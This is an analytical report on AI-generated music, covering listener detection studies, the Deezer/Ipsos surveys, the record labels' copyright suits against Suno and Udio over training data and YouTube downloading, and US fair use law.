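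Someone who flips a coin for each track has a 12.5% chance (½ × ½ × ½) of getting all three right. At that rate, about 1,125 of the 9,000 participants would have passed, but only about 270 did. The gap is far too large to be luck. One explanation is that at least one AI-generated track sounded human-made, or the reverse. If participants did equally well on every track and their answers were independent, they got each track right only 31% of the time.

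Another explanation is that people who heard no difference tended to assume that songs are human-made. Let q be the probability that such a person calls a track AI-generated. With two AI tracks and one human-made track, the person passes with probability

q² × (1 − q).

This is 12.5% if q is 0.5, but 3.2% if q is 0.2. A very low pass rate can therefore result from a strong tendency to answer "human", even if none of the tracks is especially deceptive.

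O'Brien played the three tracks to ten people. One person got all three right, and together the group got 13 of 30 judgements right (43%). The sample is too small to distinguish between the explanations. Several listeners said one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap and called it real. A test can therefore lead people to make mistakes they wouldn't make in ordinary listening.

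Deezer could clear this up by publishing the results for each track and saying whether participants could answer "don't know", an option that would also have lowered the pass rate. Even then, the survey would be poor evidence of how people would judge other AI songs. Having many participants made the results very precise for these three rock tracks, but it doesn't make up for testing so few songs.

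### Blind tests with more songs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They collected Suno songs that users had shared on Reddit up to February 2025 and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs. Two pairs were random, and in the other two the songs shared a genre and sounded alike according to a software measure. Participants could say that the first song, the second, both or neither came from AI, or that they couldn't tell.

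The researchers used a fifth pair to check that people were paying attention. It paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a song identified in its first line as not human. The researchers analysed only the 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and hadn't heard any of the songs in the other pairs before.

When participants picked one song in a pair as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs (no better than chance), 66% for similar pairs, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. An odd voice or an unnatural sound is presumably easier to notice when the two songs are otherwise much the same. But there were only ten similar pairs, and the advantage was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for some pairs being harder than others.

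These percentages leave out many wrong answers, because participants picked a single song in only 57% of cases. In the rest, they said that both songs were AI (20%), that neither was (16%), or that they couldn't tell (7%). Across all answers, they were right about a third of the time.

Participants identified about 54% of the AI songs as AI, but they also mislabeled about 43% of the human-made songs as AI. Errors this frequent are a problem for Bandcamp, which relies partly on users' reports to enforce its ban on AI music.

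Figueiredo's participants called nearly half of all songs AI-generated. If the participants in Deezer's test were equally suspicious, a habit of answering "human" can't explain why only 3% passed, and at least one of the three tracks must have been misleading.

The odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those with less than a year's practice. They were about 2.4 times as high for people who already knew of AI music services as for those who did not. Older participants did worse, and years of formal musical education brought no clear benefit. People who mentioned the vocals, the sound or the production in their comments were more often right. Detectors, by contrast, are worse at recognising generated vocals than generated accompaniment.

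Musical training doesn't always help. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training did no better than chance on AI-generated excerpts. The excerpts came from a small generator built to imitate a personal style, so the result may not apply to Suno or Udio.

There is little evidence on how genre affects whether AI-generated music sounds human. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), one group of listeners rated AI-generated instrumentals from 1 ("definitely AI") to 6 ("definitely human"). Tracks from Suno v3.5 averaged 3.64, just on the human side of the midpoint, and tracks from Stable Audio averaged 2.88. Swing sounded the most human and dubstep the least, but the differences between genres were statistically significant only for Suno's tracks, and each genre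 had only a few tracks.

All these Suno songs come from versions older than v5 and v6. Listeners would probably find it harder to recognise songs from the current models as AI-generated.

### Which songs people prefer

People may prefer one kind of music to another even when they can't tell the two apart. For *Melody or Machine* (2025), researchers played pairs of songs to listeners, mostly university students and people the researchers knew, and asked which sounded better overall. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The table converts these ratings into the chance of being preferred to a human-made song, assuming the researchers used the usual Elo scale.

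| Source of the song | Elo rating | Expected share of votes against a human-made song (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Riffusion | 1106 | 60% |
| Udio | 1093 | 59% |
| Human-made songs | 1033 | – |
| Suno (the researchers' own set) | 1014 | 47% |
| Suno (an existing collection) | 902 | 32% |

The two sets of Suno songs differ more from each other than Udio's songs differ from the human-made ones. Results for "AI music" therefore depend heavily on which songs researchers use.

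Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of listeners. In one, 32 fans of progressive metal generally preferred human compositions. In another, 101 people had difficulty telling AI-generated Japanese pop from human-made songs but found the human-made excerpts more emotionally intense.

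The finding most relevant to the record labels' claim of market harm is that some listeners like AI songs as much as competent human recordings. AI songs could therefore replace human-made ones, especially as background music. But a blind test hides the artist's name, history and reputation, which are much of what the labels sell. Someone who slightly prefers a Udio track to an unknown band's song may still choose to listen to Taylor Swift.

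### What happens when people know

Researchers can measure how an AI label affects ratings by playing everyone the same audio and changing only what they tell listeners about its origin. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the AI label. The table shows four examples from He and Sun's review.

| Music | Listeners | Effect of attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classical piano performances | 120 | Lower ratings for liking, quality and engagement |
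| Classical and electronic excerpts | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Lower liking for classical music, little or no effect for some electronic music |
| AI-generated pop songs | 64 | No general penalty, and higher ratings for positive emotion |
| Instrumental pieces by people and by AI | 300 | Listeners imagined fewer stories to go with the music |

The last result comes from *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), which found that the label had this effect whether a person or AI had really composed the piece.

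Stammer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 178 people and 76 AI-generated tracks. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. On a five-point scale, the tracks averaged 2.88 with the AI label and 3.18 as soundtracks. The researchers attributed the difference largely to listeners' attitudes to AI, because the label's effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for those attitudes and other traits.

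That explanation isn't convincing, because the estimated effect shrank only from 0.30 to 0.21 points and random assignment should already have made attitudes similar in the two groups. The study was probably too small to measure such an effect reliably. The word "soundtrack" may also have raised ratings by making people think of films. The choice of generator mattered more than the label, since Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

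A larger experiment found no clear penalty for songs presented as AI-made. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, had singers record three human-written pop songs in Norwegian, then replaced their voices with AI clones. They played the songs to 400 people in the US and the UK who didn't speak Norwegian. Half read that a human musician had made each song, and half that an AI model had. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly on any of eight measures, including liking, beauty and creativity.

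With neutral descriptions, people rated songs presented as AI-generated 4.1 points lower for liking on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 10.1 points lower to 1.9 points higher, so a modest penalty is still possible. Stories of bad behaviour more clearly reduced liking for songs attributed to human musicians, by 8.4 points.

An AI label seems to put some people off some kinds of music, particularly classical, but the effect is usually small. Labels such as Deezer's would therefore help listeners who want to avoid AI songs without necessarily driving away those who already enjoy them.

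### The Deezer/Ipsos surveys of 2025 and 2026

Ipsos repeated the opinion survey for Deezer in 2026, again with 9,000 people in the same eight countries, and Wendel published the results on 17 November. The table compares the two years. Rows marked with an asterisk cover only people who use music streaming services, about 6,700 each year.

| Opinion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services should clearly label fully AI-generated music | 80% | 80% |
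| Fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |
| AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music | 64% | 67% |
| Main charts should exclude fully AI-generated songs | 52% | 60% |
| Want to know when a service recommends such music* | 73% | 72% |
| Would listen to it at least once out of curiosity* | 66% | 61% |
| Would like to filter it out* | 45% | 41% |

In 2026, 80% of respondents also wanted labels on AI-assisted music. Deezer's tags don't meet that demand because they cover only fully AI-generated songs. In the same survey, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, but 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to create a full track with little human involvement.

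Curiosity about AI music and the wish to filter it out both declined. The samples are large enough that neither change is probably due to chance. Both may have declined because AI music has become more familiar. The share of people who say they have never listened to a fully AI-generated song fell by seven points, to 32%.

Opinion in the United States became much more negative. The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%, and the share who expect it to play a significant part in creating music fell by 11 points to 51%. The share who believe AI will reduce creativity rose by four points to 69%. If Ipsos surveyed about 1,125 people per country, the four-point rise is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce, but the two declines are much too large to be chance.

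Brazilians remained the most positive about AI, with 61% calling it a valuable tool, compared with 35% across all eight countries. The share who believed they had heard a fully AI-generated song rose from 46% to 63%. In France, 88% wanted fully AI-generated music to be labeled, and 90% wanted AI-assisted music to be labeled.

The 2025 survey also asked about the issue at the centre of the lawsuits, and 65% of respondents said the law shouldn't allow companies to train music generators on copyrighted material. A larger share, 73%, thought it unethical to use such material to generate new music without the original artist's clear approval. These answers may influence politicians, but they don't help a court decide whether training is fair use.

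### Stated wishes and actual behaviour

Deezer has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a detector and promotes its own AI labels. In October 2026, Wendel cited the 45% from the first survey as evidence of demand for the new search filter. In the second survey, published five weeks later, the figure was 41%. Deezer published the less favourable number, and Ipsos is an established pollster, so there is little reason to doubt the counts.

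The survey's design is a bigger concern. In 2025, participants took the listening test before they answered the opinion questions. More than half felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell AI music from human-made music, and this may have made them more supportive of labelling if they learned their results straight away. Respondents could also agree that services should label AI music without giving anything up. Asking them to choose between labelling and, say, a lower subscription price would have better shown how much they care.

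An independent survey by the entertainment data company Luminate found similar attitudes. Net interest in AI music, the positive share minus the negative share, fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public, with an especially notable decline among younger people. About a third of respondents were indifferent. If everyone else took a side, roughly 43% were negative and 23% positive. People were particularly negative about new songs that imitate an existing artist, the use that most directly concerns the labels.

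He and Sun describe experiments in which participants became less resistant to AI songs after listening to them, although some remained reluctant to endorse the music. The AI tracks in many new Deezer subscribers' playlists suggest that people save songs they might reject on principle if they knew AI had generated them.

Deezer will soon be able to compare what users say they want with what they do. In a Reuters story carried by the Texas station KSEV Radio 700, Lanternier said in November that the search filter would launch in December. If far fewer than 41% of users switch it on, some of the stated demand was probably weak. But many people never change their settings, and Deezer already keeps AI songs out of recommendations, so some users who dislike AI music may see no need for the filter. A better test would show the switch to a random group of users when they open the app and record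 how many turn it on.

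## What the court filings show about how Suno and Udio were trained

Suno and Udio have acknowledged in court that their training data presumably included recordings that the record labels own. The labels say they have since found millions of matching audio files in Suno's data and hundreds of thousands in Udio's. The two sides now mainly dispute whether the copying was lawful, and the court hearing the Suno case is unlikely to decide that before the second half of 2027. The labels have also filed second suits over far more recordings, raising the theoretical maximum damages against Suno from $84 million to about $9 billion.

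### Suno's first answer

The three major record companies sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024, listing 560 recordings. They asked for a court order to stop the copying and $150,000 per recording, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Suno's chief executive replied that its technology was designed to generate new music, not to memorize and repeat existing songs.

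The labels didn't yet know what was in the training data, because Suno called it confidential, so they tried to infer it from the songs Suno produced. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), they describe giving Suno the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll. They list 29 resulting songs that resemble Berry's recording, including one with a similar melody on the words "go Johnny, go, go".

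These results are suggestive, but the labels supplied the original lyrics, which already carry much of the song's rhythm, and the labels haven't said how many attempts produced no resemblance. Suno could also have learned the melody from someone else's version of the song. Stronger evidence comes from a song that opened with CashMoneyAP's "producer tag", a short sound that identifies his productions, although the prompt hadn't mentioned him. Suno almost certainly trained on recordings containing that tag, though the labels may not own them.

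The labels use these songs only as evidence of what Suno copied. They don't currently claim that the songs themselves infringe their copyrights.

Suno said in its formal answer in 2024 that building its service had required tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some belonging to the labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. That made much of this detective work unnecessary, but Suno didn't say which of the labels' recordings it had used. The labels needed to know because courts award this kind of damages for each work.

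### Matching recordings by fingerprint

The labels got access to the data during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. In UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), they describe inspecting it in secured rooms at the office of Suno's lawyers. There were too many files to check by ear, so they used Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their audio fingerprints.

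A fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of a recording's sound. Record companies routinely send their recordings to Audible Magic, which stores a fingerprint of each. The labels made fingerprints of the files in Suno's data and sent them to Audible Magic, which looked for matches in its database.

A common fingerprinting method records which frequencies are strongest at each moment and how far apart in time these peaks are. If two files share many peaks with the same frequencies and spacing, they almost certainly contain the same performance. Changing the volume or compressing the file to an MP3 leaves most of the peaks in place. A new performance of the same song has slightly different timing and sound, so its peaks don't line up. Johnny Cash's recording of "Ring of Fire" should match a copy of that recording but not another singer's cover.

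A match is strong evidence that Suno had a copy of at least part of a recording. It doesn't show that Suno acted unlawfully, which depends on whether Suno had permission or a defence such as fair use. It also doesn't show who owns the recording, and Suno says it doesn't know whether the labels own the ones they list. Finally, it can't show whether Suno trained on the file or only stored it, and the labels say that only a portion of what Suno collected went into training.

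The number of matches also overstates the number of different recordings. One hit song may be on YouTube as an official video, a lyric video and a dozen fan uploads, each of which would count as a matching file. In one passage the labels claim to have found millions of their recordings in the data, but the safer claim is the one in their description of the search, that millions of audio files matched.

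The labels don't give an error rate for the search, which might, for example, match a home video with a song playing in the background. But Suno would find it awkward to call the technology unreliable, because Suno itself uses Audible Magic to check the audio its users upload.

### The 61,026 additional recordings

On 21 May 2026, Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 of the matched recordings to the case. Warner had already settled with Suno and left the case. Suno objected that large music companies use a standard tactic of suing over a few works and then greatly expanding the list near the end of discovery. The labels blamed the timing on Suno, which they said had taken too long to hand over its data. Their earlier complaints had said they meant to expand the list, so Suno had reason to expect the request, though perhaps not its size.

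Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on 18 August to let the labels add these works to the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He accepted that the labels could sue over them but said that adding them would complicate and delay the case. He thought a fair use ruling would probably settle the main issue, and that Suno was entitled to one in reasonable time. Checking the ownership and registration of 61,026 recordings would take lawyers more than 10,000 hours, even at ten minutes each.

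Saylor suggested that the labels file a separate suit, and on 18 September they filed one over 60,202 recordings. The court assigned that case to him as well.

Suno answered on 20 October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It admitted building its models from millions of recordings and obtaining audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, but denied that this was unlawful. Its main defence is fair use. It argues that any copying took place out of public view and served to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

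### The two cases against Udio

The case against Udio in New York has followed nearly the same course. The labels sued in June 2024, and Udio answered that it had built its models from "a vast amount" of recordings, presumably including theirs. After Universal and Warner settled, Sony was left with 333 recordings in the case. It searched Udio's data with Audible Magic and asked to add 30,442 more.

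Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein refused on 29 June 2026 to let Sony add the works to the case. He wrote that adding so many near the end of document discovery would substantially change the case, and that Sony could pursue them elsewhere. Suno sent his decision to Saylor three days later to support its own objection. Sony filed its second suit against Udio on 20 July, covering 30,117 recordings.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Sony Music Entertainment says it found hundreds of thousands of matching files. If that means at least 200,000 files, each a different recording, Sony is suing over at most about 15% of the recordings it found.

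Sony also accuses Udio of keeping the copied recordings as a permanent library for training later models, testing, and developing new products. If a court treated that library separately from the training, Sony could win on the stored copies even if the training was lawful. Sony says discovery confirmed its recordings were in the data, but much of its account of how Udio uses the library is still an allegation.

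Sony also argues that Udio must have known it needed permission, because Udio's terms of service require users to let it train on whatever they upload. This is weak evidence, since companies often ask for permission as a precaution, even when they believe a use is legal without it.

Sony quotes Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, as saying that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. The sample of prompt logs that a court ordered Udio to hand over on 1 December could be used to check that estimate. If the estimate is right, it would help Sony argue that people use Udio as a substitute for existing music. But someone who asks for a birthday song in the style of ABBA probably wasn't choosing between that and an ABBA record.

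### Downloading from YouTube

The labels also accuse both companies of stream-ripping, which means saving permanent copies of audio that a service offers only for streaming. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and a similar program, YT-DL. Sony says Udio used YT-DLP too.

The labels accuse Suno and Udio of using software that gets around YouTube's protection against downloading. A YouTube video has one address for its page, which viewers see, and a hidden one for the media file. The labels say YouTube encrypts the file's address with a "rolling cipher", a method it changes from time to time, to stop outside programs from downloading the file.

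US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, but not measures that only prevent copying. It does restrict the sale of tools for circumventing copy protection. Suno argues that the labels are confusing access with copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Anyone can watch a YouTube video for free, so in Suno's view YouTube's cipher doesn't control access to anything. The labels reply that it controls access to the file, which ordinary viewers never get.

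Udio made a similar argument in New York, but Hellerstein let the claim go ahead on 15 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Saylor allowed the claim against Suno on 18 August, the same day he refused the additional recordings. Both judges decided only that the labels had described a plausible violation, not that Suno or Udio had broken the law.

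Saylor wrote that the outcome would depend on how the cipher and the download programs work. He noted that the programs might reach the files through authorised means or might bypass YouTube's protection. A web browser also has to find the media file to play a video, so much may depend on whether YT-DLP does what a browser does or something YouTube has tried to block.

The labels argue that fair use is no defence to this claim. If they are right, Suno could win on training and still owe damages for how it obtained the recordings. The allegations may also weaken Suno's fair use defence, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026). Suno also disputes the labels' right to bring the claim, presumably because the cipher belongs to YouTube.

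### How Suno trained v6

Suno says it trained its newest models, v6, only on what it calls "Partner Data". But its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in a Billboard podcast that v6 builds on the outputs of earlier versions and on data from their users (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" and accuse Suno of "knowledge distillation", which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned.

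An older model could have learned the sound of a steel guitar from the labels' country recordings and then generated thousands of country songs for Suno's users. If v6 trained on those songs, it could have learned the same sound without Suno copying any label recordings to train v6. Suno says its training material included its users' creations, so both sides' descriptions could be accurate.

Fingerprints would do little to resolve this dispute because the older models' songs are new sounds, which wouldn't normally match anything in Audible Magic's database. The labels would need Suno's records of how much of the v6 training data came from its older models.

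The labels also face a legal difficulty, because the copyright in a recording doesn't cover independently made imitations of its sound. The September suit makes two infringement claims, one for recordings made before 1972 and one for those made after, and a circumvention claim. All three concern the copying Suno did to build its earlier models. The argument about v6 may therefore matter most for the remedy. If the labels win, they will presumably want the court to stop Suno from switching to v6 and continuing as before.

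### Why $9 billion is a ceiling

US law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages, which a court sets for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table shows these amounts multiplied by the number of recordings in each case.

| Case | Recordings | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
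|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno, first suit | 560 | $0.42 million | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| Suno, second suit | 60,202 | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |
| Udio, first suit | 333 | $0.25 million | $10.0 million | $50.0 million |
| Udio, second suit | 30,117 | $22.6 million | $904 million | $4.52 billion |

To win $9 billion, the labels would have to defeat the fair use defence, prove that they own all 60,202 recordings, show that Suno infringed them wilfully and persuade the court to award the maximum for each one. If the court ruled that training was fair use, Suno would owe nothing for the copying covered by that ruling. The law also treats a compilation as one work, so the total could shrink if the court counted albums instead of songs.

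The $84 million ceiling may be too high because it is based on the original list of 560 recordings, which dates from when Warner was still a plaintiff. If the list included Warner's recordings, fewer than 560 remain in the case.

As evidence of wilfulness, the labels cite Antonio Rodriguez, an early Suno investor who said he had accepted the risk of lawsuits when he invested. His statement shows that he saw a legal risk, but it is weaker evidence that Suno's managers believed their copying was illegal. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent.

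The stream-ripping claim could add as much as $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention. If Suno circumvented the cipher once for each recording in the second suit, the total would be about $150 million. That is far less than $9 billion, but more than three times the minimum damages for infringing the same recordings.

Even without finding wilful infringement, a court could award $1.81 billion, which would seriously threaten Suno, a company that raised just over $400 million in June 2026. The long list therefore gives the labels bargaining power whatever a court eventually awards.

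### Deezer's figures and DistroKid's records

In their September complaint against Suno, the labels cite Deezer's July report on AI uploads to argue that AI songs are flooding the market for human recordings. PayAuthors summarises the finding as AI tracks exceeding half of daily new uploads in July. Deezer had reported this for peak days in June, so either the labels or PayAuthors simplified it.

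Deezer's report is useful to the labels because Deezer is outside the lawsuit and the report shows that AI songs reach the same services as the labels' recordings. But Deezer counts songs from all generators, not just Suno, and Suno can cite Deezer's finding that few people play AI songs.

In its case against Udio, Sony cites the number of songs generated, a measure even further removed from listening. Udio was reportedly producing ten files per second in May 2024, or 864,000 a day. In January 2025, when Deezer published its first count, it was receiving only about 10,000 AI songs a day from all generators. Even if all of them came from Udio, they would be little more than 1% of Udio's earlier daily output. Sony argues that songs people play on Udio's own site also take time away from Sony's recordings, which is plausible, but Sony gives no figure for this in the complaint.

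Better evidence could come from the DistroKid records that Universal and Sony requested through a Manhattan court in October. They requested the records for the Suno case, in which DistroKid isn't a defendant, although Houghton writes in his headline that the labels "sue" DistroKid. The company told him that it was a third party and would cooperate with the legal process. Universal has a separate suit against DistroKid in Delaware, which Sony isn't part of.

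DistroKid's royalty figures could help either side in the Suno case. If AI songs earned a growing share of the royalties DistroKid collects, the labels would have direct evidence that money was moving away from human-made music. If AI songs made up half of deliveries but earned 1% of royalties, Suno could argue that hardly anyone wants to hear them. The figures may not separate Suno's songs from those of other generators, and they would depend on the accuracy of DistroKid's detector. The labels would need the figures soon, because the first expert reports in the case are due on 28 January 2027.

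### Suits by other rights holders

Suno's admissions have made it easier for others to sue. When the music company Reservoir sued in California in October, it cited Suno's own answer, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Reservoir also accuses Suno of using tools from Bright Data, which collects data from websites. Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music had sued both Suno and Bright Data, but they dropped Bright Data on 19 October and continued against Suno, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026).

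Independent musicians have also sued. Country singer Tony Justice filed a proposed class action, and Saylor let its stream-ripping claim go ahead two days after he allowed the labels' claim. In May 2026 the company behind the duo The American Dollar sued Suno in New York, saying Suno had nearly wiped out its licensing income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. A small company's accounts from before and after Suno's launch could be better evidence of market harm than upload counts, if the company can rule out other causes for the drop in income.

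In November, the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights filed separate suits against Suno in California. They are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars (Law360, *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*). The Presley suit was filed on 6 November (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*). Presley's rights holders say Suno lets users imitate his voice and identity (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*). They rely partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's names, images and voices (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*).

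The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery had already brought a class action against Suno over the use of artists' names and identities. They make no copyright claim and don't object to machines making country music or any other genre, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss the case and that 16 artists, including The Chicks, have joined it.

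Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so Suno can't use it to defeat identity claims. Licences from record labels may not protect it either. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs argue that a label's right to license a recording doesn't include the right to license the performer's identity. If they win, Suno may need permission from artists as well as from labels.

### The timetable

In the labels' first case against Suno, the deadline for asking the court to decide fair use without a trial has moved at least twice. It was once 8 January 2027, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and by July 2026 it was 9 April 2027. On 30 October, Saylor moved it to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The two sides will then need time to respond to each other's arguments, so a ruling before the second half of 2027 is unlikely.

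On the day Saylor changed the schedule, Suno asked him to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. Suno argued that the two cases raise the same questions, including whether market dilution counts as harm and whether the law protects YouTube's cipher. Saylor had already said in August that he could pause a parallel case for this reason. A pause would spare both sides from examining 60,202 recordings that may not matter, but it would also leave the $9 billion claim against Suno unresolved for at least another six months.

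## Whether training on copyrighted recordings is lawful

As of early December 2026, no US court had decided whether a company may train a song generator on copyrighted recordings without permission. Courts have accepted fair use for training on books and rejected it for training a legal search tool. They disagree about whether large numbers of competing AI works count as market harm. The labels' use of Deezer's upload counts depends on the answer. A court in Germany, which has no general fair use rule, has ruled against Suno on most points.

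### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for judging fair use:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

Judges weigh the factors together and don't just count how many favour each side. The first and fourth usually matter most.

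Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court tightened this test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, so the Court held that the first factor favored Goldsmith despite Warhol's new style.

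### Why Suno copied the recordings

Suno argues on the first factor that a model learns patterns from recordings and uses them to make new songs. Nobody listens to the stored training copies. Courts have allowed this kind of copying before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court ruled that this was fair use even though the new games competed with Sega's. Google won a similar ruling in 2015 after scanning millions of whole books to build a search tool.

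Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno also cites two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in San Francisco. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result for Meta's Llama models. Both judges considered the training highly transformative.

The labels answer that Suno copied music to make more music. People play a Johnny Cash record or a Suno country song for much the same reason. On this view, the labels' recordings and Suno's songs share a purpose, as the two pictures of Prince did, regardless of how much computation came between them.

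The labels' position became stronger on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide a fair use case about AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its research service Westlaw (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

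ROSS lost even though it never showed its users a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law and ROSS used them to build another tool for the same purpose. They called this "minimally transformative, at best". They also distinguished *Sega*, where the copying had been necessary, writing, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker.

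Suno says it built its newest models, v6, without unlicensed recordings. If that is true, Suno will find it harder to argue that it ever needed them. It could reply that v6 was only possible because of the earlier models, but that would support the labels' complaint that v6 still depends on the original copying.

Suno can point to large differences between the two cases. ROSS's software created no new text. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) notes that ROSS competed more directly with the source of its training data than most AI companies do. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The judges described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno case doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit.

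Lawyers nevertheless expect rights holders to try the same reasoning against generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) takes that view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. ROSS had until 3 November to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026), and has reportedly said it will go to the Supreme Court.

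### The right to imitate a recording

Suno has another argument that a company training on books does not have. Under Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the copyright in a recording doesn't extend to a new recording made entirely of other sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original. A company could hire a singer and a band to reproduce every detail of Cash's "Ring of Fire". It would need a licence for the composition, and imitating Cash's voice might violate his estate's identity rights, but the new recording wouldn't infringe Sony's copyright in the original recording.

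This supports Suno's fair use defence. If the songs it generates are lawful imitations, copying recordings to produce them resembles the copying in *Sega*, which led to lawful competing games. And if Congress chose to allow imitations, a court shouldn't treat sales lost to them as a harm that copyright is meant to prevent.

The labels can reply that section 114(b) allows the imitation but not the copies Suno made beforehand. The hired singer can learn by listening to Cash's record, whereas Suno stored copies of millions of recordings. The labels could also argue that a model's songs aren't "independent" of the recordings it was trained on, but this argument is weaker, because the hired singer's performance depends on the original too.

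The labels are probably right that section 114(b) doesn't excuse the training copies, because those duplicate the recorded sounds. But the section weakens their argument about market harm, because it permits imitations without limiting their number. Congress wrote the rule in the 1970s, when an imitation took musicians and studio time and nobody could make thousands in a day. That is a good reason for Congress to reconsider it.

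The section applies only to recordings, so it doesn't protect Suno from music publishers.

### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favours the labels because recordings are creative works. The Third Circuit found that it slightly favoured ROSS because headnotes are published and largely factual. But judges rarely give this factor much weight.

Suno's copying of whole recordings seems to count against it under the third factor, though Google copied whole books and won. Much depends on what a court measures. In 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, deciding the ROSS case in the District of Delaware, considered how much of the headnotes reached the public. None did, so he decided this factor in ROSS's favor, although ROSS lost overall.

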